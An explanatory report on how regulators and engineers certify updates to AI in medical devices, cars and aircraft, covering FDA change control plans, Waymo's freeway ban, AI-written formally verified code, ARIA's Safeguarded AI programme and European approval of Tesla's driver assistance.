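The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining on new data from the same kind of patient or adding support for another scanner model. The device must keep its intended use. A manufacturer needs a new submission for a significant change outside the plan, and usually for a change that departs from the protocol or a change to the plan itself.

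Two of the agency's hypothetical examples show how strict this is. In one, a manufacturer follows its protocol to retrain a hospital monitor for better sensitivity, and finds that the new model can also predict a patient's decline before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability. In the other, a manufacturer makes a planned improvement to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. This change also needs a new submission.

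The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement, in which a plan replaces separate applications for the changes it covers.

### Updating a program that reads lung scans

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the first version if any of these are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, report how the update went under an authorised plan. (The team includes staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA.)

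The new version had to identify more than 30 percent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 80 percent of those without it (its specificity). The manufacturer also had to show that neither figure was more than 10 percentage points worse than before. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
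|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed, though the two versions disagreed about only 10 patients. The totals imply that the new version was right about eight of them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time, so the results are good evidence that the update did little harm but only weak evidence that it helped. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases.

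A 10-point margin is wide for a device that starts at 41 percent sensitivity. A version that found 32 percent of cases would be within the margin despite losing more than a fifth of the detections. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the one before, three 9-point losses could reduce sensitivity to 14 percent, so the comparison with the original matters. A margin this wide would be very hard to defend for a braking system.

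Testing both versions on the same patients makes small differences easier to see. But the manufacturer already knew how the first version had performed on them, and each reuse gives developers another chance to fit the model to the test data. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not a new independent validation.

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, had one. The study it describes could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Use is growing in radiology, where 34 AI devices had a plan by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. The public summaries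 for those devices did not mention continuous monitoring or the drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may cover both, but doctors who use the devices cannot check.

The EU AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

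### Software updates to cars

In countries that use type approval, UN Regulation 156 governs software updates to vehicles. An authority must first certify the carmaker's system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The carmaker must record which software each vehicle has, assess before each update whether the update affects safety or an approved function, and protect updates from tampering. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or go into a safe state.

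If a carmaker retrains the network in its automatic emergency braking and the change affects the braking function's approval, the carmaker has to go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or ask for new tests. The rules for the braking function, not Regulation 156, set the standard for how well the new network must perform. A car whose retrained network no longer detects a pedestrian in a dark coat might still stop for every test dummy.

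The ISO specification for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, also covers the period after release. Carmakers collect data from vehicles in use, evaluate any new risks and periodically re-examine the assurance argument. If they retrain the model, they must validate and approve it again before it returns to use in vehicles. Counting specific errors, such as missed stop signs, is more useful than counting crashes, which are too rare to show that a claim in the safety case is wrong.

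### Releasing an update in stages

Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it gradually. They can first run the new version in shadow mode while the old one controls the car. Engineers then examine the moments when the two disagree, which takes far less work than checking every mile. Comparing the versions misses errors that both make. It also can't fully show how the new version would drive, because other road users are reacting to the old one.

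Trying an update on a small fleet fills part of that gap. It is a good way to catch frequent faults but almost no help with the rarest ones. If 100 cars with the new version each drive 200 miles a day, a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles has a 95 percent chance of showing up within about 15 days. A fault that appears once in 100 million miles would take about 41 years to reach the same chance.

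Developers can also widen the operating domain in steps, for instance from dry streets to wet ones and then to faster roads, but they need separate evidence for each step.

### Regenerating the evidence at every change

Retraining can take days, while a conventional approval can take months or years. Some researchers therefore propose continuous certification, in which the development pipeline, the chain of software tools that trains, tests and releases a model, produces new evidence for each version. If an engineer added 5,000 night images to a braking network's training data, the pipeline would:

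1. record the data, code and settings behind the new version;
2. retrain the network and repeat every test, with separate results for each listed condition;
3. compare the results with limits written in a form that a computer can check;
4. attach the results to the claims they support in the safety case;
5. block the release if the network misses a limit or if the records are incomplete.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing machine learning of all kinds. Researchers have built prototypes of many of these tools, including some that automatically block updates that miss a safety threshold. Far fewer have tested them in realistic production or over long periods, and the tools rarely link problems in service to the training records and the people responsible. This is evidence that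 the engineering is feasible, but it does not show that a pipeline can keep a safety-critical product safe through years of updates.

A more basic objection is that automated checks repeat any omissions and errors in the original argument. If nobody thought of pedestrians in dark coats, the pipeline will approve every version without testing for them. It will also enforce a wrong limit, such as the 3 percent the SMIRK team used instead of the required 1 percent.

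Speed adds another problem. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5 percent chance of passing the tests by luck. If developers try 20 unsafe versions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent

The objection is a good reason to keep people in charge of the list of hazards and the limits, but the pipeline is still worth using. People who repeat thousands of tests by hand get tired and skip some, while a pipeline will check for every past mistake that someone has turned into a test. An authority could approve the tests and limits, and require fresh test data from time to time and a new test after each serious incident. The FDA's plans already work partly this way, since the manufacturer uses its own results to decide whether to release a planned update.

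### Waymo loses permission to use freeways

Federal law lets US carmakers certify their own cars, but California also requires a permit to run cars without a driver. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years on city streets. A year later it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

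On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective steps by Waymo, but these did not solve the problem.

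The order bars Waymo from offering paid rides or testing without a driver on freeways. It applies only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. This was the company's second freeway halt in the state in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026), and its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

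Waymo has recalled its software several times. In June 2024, it recalled 672 driverless cars after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix. The remedy in such a recall is a software update, which needs its own safety evidence.

Nobody could have predicted these events from Waymo's strong crash record, because its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Even a record that included them might have looked reassuring, since a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. The evidence gathered before release apparently did not establish that the cars would reliably recognise a closed lane, and the problem became clear only when they drove on real freeways.

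The events do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, who also drive into work zones. If the cars are safer overall, the bar could lead to more injuries than it prevents. But road workers have little protection from a car that misreads a closure, and the first fix had failed, so the DMV had good reason to demand better evidence for the second.

To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. The closures would have to vary in their cones, signs, lighting and police instructions, because a car that has learned to handle the closure at Burlingame may still fail at a different one.

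## Using AI to design the system instead of running inside it

Engineers can use AI only during development, which avoids the need for new evidence every time a network is retrained. A model drafts requirements, control code, tests or proofs, and the finished product contains only conventional software, which existing standards cover.

The approach works only for functions that engineers can specify. An AI tool can write the logic that determines when a car brakes, but recognising pedestrians in camera images still requires a learned component.

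### From a braking requirement to a proved program

Suppose a team uses a general-purpose model to develop a controller that brakes for stationary obstacles. The team starts with the requirements, and AI can already find mistakes in these. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gave Anthropic's Claude a sample design file in which a car must stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. Claude calculated that this would require decelerating at 38.6 metres per second squared, about 3.9 times gravity and more than tyres can provide on any surface. It could not explain why the distance was 10 metres, because the file gave no reason. An engineer would still have to decide what the distance should be.

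Say the engineers assume that the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared or more on a wet road, and that the brakes take half a second to respond. At a speed of v metres per second, the car then needs this distance to stop:

0.5v + v² ÷ 10 metres

At 100 km/h that is about 91 metres. The engineers turn the formula into two formal conditions. The controller must brake whenever the gap is no longer than this distance, and it must not brake when the gap exceeds this distance by more than 10 metres. Without the second condition, a program that always brakes would count as correct.

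The AI then writes the program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The two conditions become postconditions, which state what the code must achieve. The verifier tries to prove them for every permitted speed and gap. If it fails, the AI revises the code or adds steps to the proof.

A proof can expose mistakes that ordinary tests miss. Suppose the program stores speed in millimetres per second as a 32-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. At about 167 km/h, the square of the speed passes that limit, and on most computers it becomes a large negative number. The calculated stopping distance is then negative, so the car never brakes. Tests up to 130 km/h would pass, but if the engineers specify the 32-bit limit in Dafny, the verifier rejects the program.

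The proof applies to the Dafny source, but the car runs machine code produced by a translator and a compiler. The team therefore has to test the compiled program on the car's computer, including how quickly it responds. They also have to show that the real brakes achieve the assumed deceleration. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets a proof replace some reviews and tests. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, notes that turning a proof into certification evidence still takes considerable expert work, because assessors want a structured safety case rather than raw results.

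In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) try to automate more of this work with FORGE, a system in which a language model drafts Java code and a chain of established engineering tools checks it. They report that FORGE produces evidence relevant to safety standards, and they call this "a step toward certification". The developer never has to read the formal models that FORGE uses, which saves time, but somebody still has to confirm that FORGE checks the properties that matter for safety.

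### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. In aviation, DO-330 sets out the evidence they need to do this. The amount of evidence depends on what the tool could get wrong and on the level of the software. There are five tool qualification levels, and TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
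|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers use its result to cut other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, without affecting other work | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If a model wrote level A code and nobody checked that code, the model would have to be qualified at tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), which takes about as much rigour as level A software itself. Nobody could trace the model's weights to requirements, which is the problem the team had hoped to avoid by keeping the model out of the running system. A proof checker that replaces some of the tests needs only TQL-4, because it can miss an error but cannot add one to the code. Teams therefore have good reason to qualify the checker instead of the model.

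Qualification also ties developers to one version of a tool. They need a document stating what the tool should do, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling its faults, and controls that keep everyone on the qualified version. *ESBMC* warns that each release that changes a tool's abilities may need to be qualified again. Suppliers replace general-purpose models so often that requalifying them each time would be hard to sustain.

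Part 8 of ISO 26262 gives carmakers a similar test. They first ask whether a fault in a software tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. If it could, they ask how confident they are that they would prevent or catch the fault. If their confidence is high, the tool gets the lowest of three tool confidence levels and needs no qualification. An AI tool that writes braking code could meet this condition if a proof checker and independent tests examine all of the code.

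EASA allows a tool to go unqualified only if its output is fully and independently verified. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Spot checks are not full verification, and a model's check of its own work is not independent. The table shows how this condition applies to common uses of AI.

| What the AI does | How others can check it | Can the AI go unqualified? |
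|---|---|---|
| Writes control code | Proof against a reviewed specification, plus the usual reviews and tests | Yes |
| Writes a proof | A separate proof checker | Yes, but the checker needs qualification |
| Writes tests | Reviewers compare each test with its requirement, and coverage reveals gaps | Yes, if they do both |
| Drafts a list of hazards | Engineers carry out their own analysis and compare the two | Yes, but it saves little work |
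| Reviews code and reports no errors | Somebody repeats the review | No, if the AI replaces the human reviewer |
| Summarises test results | Somebody compares the summary with the records | No, if nobody does |

Most of the uses that fail are ones where the AI could leave something out. An engineer can see a wrong line of code, but a report of "no errors found" looks the same whether the review was good or bad.

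### Deciding task by task

A framework published in October 2026 makes this decision separately for each piece of engineering work. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes five arrangements:

- **Type A:** AI produces something, and a deterministic check accepts or rejects it.
- **Type B:** AI produces something, and a statistical check accepts it if its estimated chance of error is low enough.
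- **Type C:** A named person makes the decision, either with advice from AI or by accepting an AI draft.
- **Type D:** An established conventional tool does the work, because AI would add nothing useful.
- **Type E:** AI takes no part, usually because people do the work.

Only Type A clearly meets EASA's condition, and only if the check covers everything that matters. Type B is weaker because engineers verify just a sample. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 accepted outputs and find no errors, and they would have to start again after a material change to the model. Type C depends on how well the person checks. Tan points out that a recorded human approval shows who was responsible but doesn't show that the decision was right.

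Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, and divided the analysis into 17 tasks. AI wrote a program to generate the spar's shape, which passed all 23 geometric checks at the first attempt. Conventional tools then calculated the stresses. Some looked acceptable, but the evidence did not show that the calculation was fine-grained enough to trust them, so the framework sent them to an engineer instead of passing them. This was one trial by the framework's own author, who does not claim that it shows the spar is safe or that AI saved time.

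### How much verified software AI can write

AI models are now good at completing proofs for small programs that people have already written and specified. DafnyBench contains 782 such programs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Claude 3 Opus had the best result when the benchmark came out, at 68 percent. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7 percent, or 725 programs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

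Writing both the code and the proof from a formal specification is harder. The Vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000 such problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the benchmark's first results, which used older models such as GPT-5. Counting a problem as solved if at least one model solved it, the models solved 82.2 percent of the problems in Dafny, 44.3 percent in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 26.8 percent in Lean. Dafny's verifier finds many proof steps automatically, whereas in Lean the model has to write out more of them.

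The hardest version starts from an informal description, so the AI must write the specification too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, VCG, on 687 programming-contest problems in Rust. It succeeded in 7.8 percent of attempts. The highest previously published figure was 5.5 percent, although the two tests followed different procedures.

A verifier can also accept a program without checking that its answers are right. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of its programs on a set of simple tasks. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved nothing about whether their answers were right. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. The earlier system relied on checks while the program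 runs, so the fault is in reporting its acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

VCG rejects programs whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5 percent of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on another failed hidden tests. One likely cause is that some specifications are too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would meet that specification.

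Most of these programs are also tiny. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes benchmarks whose programs average 19 lines. Larger programs need specifications for many interacting parts, so high scores on short exercises are weak evidence of how well AI would handle a complete brake controller. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink et al. (2026) go from an algorithm's description to a verified program, but with a person supervising. None of these studies tests whether a certification authority would accept AI-written proofs as part of the evidence for a product.

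### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to the physical effects of AI systems, including very capable ones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. For the brake controller, it would include the car's speed, the road's grip and the delay in the brakes.
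- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as a limit on the probability of a collision.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The system can also include conventional safeguards, such as a backup controller. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI must supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper lets the solution take effect only if the proof is valid. Since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, the gatekeeper can be simple even if the AI is not.

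Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in powerful AI, because testers may miss dangerous behaviour and because conditions change after release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but bridge engineers also rely on tests, inspections and large safety margins.

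### What Safeguarded AI now funds

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to build tools for models and proofs, train specialised AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in physical systems. The programme has since changed a great deal.

ARIA explained in November 2025 that it had cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning work because it expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme moved £18 million from that work to tools. It also dropped a planned second call for projects in physical systems, but let the existing projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

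The programme's director, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. A further reason for the change, according to the plan, is that early international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now has two parts, tools and applications, and the applications start with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

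Earlier work gives some reason for optimism about software. In HACMS, a US defence research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. People wrote most of the proofs by hand, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the software. Ammann expects AI to reduce this effort. Her plan mentions car electronics, medical-device controllers and flight dynamics as possible later applications.

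### Can a proof say anything about the physical world?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, where accidents happen. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain bugs in the code, but it could not rule out a broken transistor or guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so about 80 percent of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

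The brake controller has the same limit. Its proof holds only if the car can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared or more. If ice reduces this to 1 metre per second squared, a car that starts to brake 91 metres from an obstacle at 100 km/h will hit it at about 90 km/h, even though the software has met its specification.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. It needs to be sound, meaning that the real system always stays within the range the model allows. For example, engineers don't need to predict a road's exact grip if they can establish a minimum. If conditions fall outside the model, a runtime monitor can detect this and switch to a more cautious controller.

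It is difficult to find a minimum that is both true and useful. If the engineers allowed for ice everywhere, the stopping distance at 100 km/h would be about 400 metres, and the car would brake for distant obstacles on dry roads. They could measure grip as the car drives and adjust the distance, but then the proof would depend on the accuracy of the measurement. A sound and useful model is realistic for a machine in a controlled building, but a model that includes pedestrians and other drivers is much harder to build.

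Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal, goes further in a comment on Ammann's post. He thinks useful models of this kind are not feasible for important safety properties, and calls the proposal "vaporware" until somebody demonstrates it. He also argues that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That argument is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. His demand for a demonstration is fair, but the programme is less likely to supply one soon because ARIA decided to drop its second call for projects in physical systems.

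Critics also doubt that anyone can write a complete safety specification. Ammann answers that engineers can describe the states a particular system must avoid without defining safety in general, and that people can inspect a written specification and use AI to look for gaps in it. She accepts that the method does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Written requirements make mistakes easier to find, but the Boeing 737 MAX also had written requirements, and reviewers still missed the danger.

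### Can reviewers keep up?

If AI produces more than people can check, they can't meet the condition of full and independent verification. The best measurements of this problem come from ordinary commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed.

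They came close to that target ten months later, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after release. This is good evidence that AI did not cause a large increase in obvious faults, but rare faults could have increased without affecting these figures much, because developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem.

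Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. A few very active contributors may therefore account for much of the difference.

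Proofs could reduce reviewers' work, because a person who trusts the proof checker can read the specification instead of all the code. Ammann's plan cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program on its own. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 80 hours to get through it. A specification may be much shorter, but an error in it can undermine the whole proof, so reviewers have to read it more carefully.

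### When the same model writes the code and the tests

When a model writes both a program and its tests, the same misinterpretation of a requirement can appear in both. Suppose the car's sensor reports speed in metres per second, but the model writes the program for kilometres per hour. At 100 km/h the sensor reports 27.8, which the program treats as 27.8 km/h. It calculates a stopping distance of about 10 metres instead of 91. If the tests use the same wrong unit, the program passes them all.

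A second model helps less than it may seem to. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, and that larger, more accurate models often made the same mistakes even when from different companies. As with redundant networks, engineers can't multiply the two models' error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

It is safer for people to write the specification and the most important tests, while AI writes the code and the proof. Engineers can also test the specification by giving it answers they know to be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues describe an existing check, Post2Exe, that does this automatically. For the brake controller, engineers could try a program that always brakes and one that never does. If the specification accepts either, they need to correct it before the AI writes any code.

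## Specialised and general-purpose models compared

A machine that must recognise people in camera images needs a learned component while it runs. Its designers can train a small network for that one task, or adapt a large general-purpose model to control the machine. The choice largely determines what evidence they can give a certifier.

### The evidence each model leaves

The runway-steering network that Paul and colleagues studied has about 2,300 weights and learned from images of one runway. A contrasting hypothetical example is a model of five billion weights that a robot maker buys from an AI company and trains further on its own recordings.

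| Evidence | Small network | Large adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can record where every image came from | The robot maker knows its own recordings, but usually not the supplier's data |
| Fixed version | The developer owns the weights and can freeze them | The maker can freeze a copy it holds, but not a model on the supplier's servers |
| Execution time | Every input needs the same number of operations | Longer answers take longer |
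| Memory for the weights | About 9 kilobytes | About 5 gigabytes, at one byte per weight |
| Support over decades | The developer can retrain from its own data | Only the supplier can repeat the original training |

The robot maker can't confirm that a public test image is new to the model, because the supplier may have trained on it. Testing on new recordings avoids that problem, but the results don't show whether the supplier's training data included people in dark coats at night.

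The large model probably handles unusual situations better, because its training data are likely to include more kinds of clothing, weather and vehicle than a small company could photograph. A small network like ADIMA's classifier has no category for anything outside its task. But the robot maker would have to demonstrate the large model's advantage by testing.

Execution time matters because a correct answer can arrive too late. Many large models produce an answer one piece at a time, and the computer reads all the weights from memory for each piece. Reading five billion one-byte weights at 100 gigabytes a second takes 0.05 seconds. An answer of four pieces therefore takes 0.2 seconds, and one of 40 pieces takes two seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 40 metres. Designers can remove much of this variation in time by making the model output a fixed number of steering and speed values.

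Running even a small network in a way that engineers can trace takes work. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, by researchers at Airbus and ONERA, presents a new compiler, the program that turns a network into instructions for a chip. The usual compiler, TVM, transforms a network in so many ways that its output is hard to trace. The new one saves the result of each step for engineers to check and fixes the order of operations in advance, which makes the execution time more predictable. The researchers demonstrated it in simulation on LeNet-5, a network of about 60,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. The chip's standard design holds 262,144 weights at a time, enough for all of LeNet-5, whereas the five-billion-weight model would need about 19,000 loads per pass.

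TVM's developers had also stopped supporting the researchers' accelerator. Airliners can fly for 30 years, far longer than most software suppliers support a product. A contract can require a supplier to deposit a model's weights and training records with a third party, but a robot maker has to negotiate that before it depends on the model.

Large companies depend on suppliers too. Mercedes-Benz developed its latest driving assistance with Nvidia for Western markets and with Momenta for China, according to EVMagz. *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026) reports that Mercedes will also fit software from the British company Wayve within two years. Mercedes will need separate evidence for each supplier's software.

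According to *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), better performance would not make up for these gaps. The guidelines, which cover AI in aviation and space, also call for traceability, representative data, monitoring in operation and a deterministic fallback, a backup that always responds the same way to the same input. A large model with a conventional monitor and backup could meet the last two requirements, but would need its supplier's help to meet the first two.

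### How reliably general models handle physical tasks

General models can now do useful physical work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. Language models can also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 71 percent.

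Kelly and colleagues at Google tested consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). Its 544 questions are easy for people, but they built them from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, they averaged 86 percent.

If the models had always failed on the same 3 percent of questions and their variants, repetition would have left the score at about 97 percent. The lower figure means that a model often answers a question correctly once and then gets it, or a near copy, wrong. Five independent tries at 97 percent each would produce a similar drop:

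0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86, or 86 percent

Engineers can keep a machine away from conditions in which it always fails, but they cannot prevent intermittent errors this way. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. These were exam questions, so the percentages do not carry over to robots, but robots and cars depend heavily on vision.

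### Why a high success rate is weak evidence of safety

A success rate counts every failure equally, while a safety target covers only the dangerous ones. Suppose robot A fails on 4 percent of picks, always by dropping the part into a tray. Robot B fails on only 1 percent, but in one failure out of 100 its arm swings into a walkway. At 120 picks an hour, robot B's rate of dangerous failures is:

120 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.012 per hour

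Robot B has the better success rate, but it fails dangerously about once every 83 hours, which is 12,000 times as often as SIL 2 permits. A trial of 1,000 picks would probably not reveal this, because there is about a 90 percent chance that the arm would never swing into the walkway during the trial.

The 96 percent success rate on the Mercedes lines therefore shows that the robot can do the job, but not how often it might hurt someone. A conventional safeguard that stops the robot when a person comes near could make even a robot with a 61 percent success rate safe, but it would still fail too often to be useful.

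### End-to-end and modular driving systems

In a modular driving system, one network detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a planner chooses a path. These components exchange information that engineers can read, such as "pedestrian, 32 metres ahead, moving left". Requirements like Hawkins's for stop signs apply to the interfaces between them.

An end-to-end system learns to turn camera images directly into a driving path, largely from recordings of people driving. Wayve (2026) describes its technology this way. Tesla trains its system on "billions of kilometers of real-world driving data", according to Electrek (2026).

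Supporters of end-to-end driving point out that interfaces discard information. For example, a list of objects might not record that a pedestrian is looking at a phone unless an engineer thought to include it. An end-to-end model can learn to use such details, and more driving data can improve the whole system at once.

The disadvantage is that engineers have fewer places to look for a fault. If the car doesn't slow down for a pedestrian, the model may have failed to detect the person, predicted the wrong movement or chosen a bad path. Developers can add an output that shows the objects detected, but this display could be right while the path is wrong. Most of the evidence must then come from tests of the whole car.

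Modular systems are easier to investigate, but not necessarily safe. Neural networks produce many of the values passed between modules, and the whole system can fail even when each component meets its requirements. A mixture is often the better choice for assurance, with a learned model proposing a path and separate software, using its own sensors, checking that path for collisions.

### What European authorities have accepted

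In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in the Netherlands under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since changed to Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW stresses that the system is driver assistance and that the car does not drive itself. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they remain responsible and must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. Sensors check whether drivers are paying attention, and the system warns those who are not and eventually locks them out for a time.

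The approval is based on UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and on an EU exemption for new technology. Traficom, the Finnish authority, says applicants for such an exemption must show at least the level of safety that current rules require.

Electrek reports that the test programme included more than 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 track scenarios, and that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving and from more than 1,000 test runs that RDW did itself. RDW also compared Teslas using the system with recent models without it, and checked Tesla's statistical analysis.

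This was a substantial investigation, but it could reveal only fairly common faults. If a fault never appeared in 1.8 million kilometres, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that it occurs less often than once every 600,000 kilometres.

By June, Dutch drivers had covered another 24 million kilometres without any "relevant incidents", a term that RDW does not define in its explanation. At the 2025 US death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so there would probably be no deaths even if the system were three times as dangerous as human drivers. The safety record also reflects the car and its driver together, because a driver who takes over in time can prevent a crash that the model would have caused.

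RDW first stated that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance, but in June it made the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe".

Drivers may stop watching the road, which is a serious concern. After 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep, a US congressman asked the federal road-safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). RDW warns that the US and European software are not comparable, so the videos are weak evidence about European cars, and the miles Teslas have driven in the US are weak evidence for a European approval.

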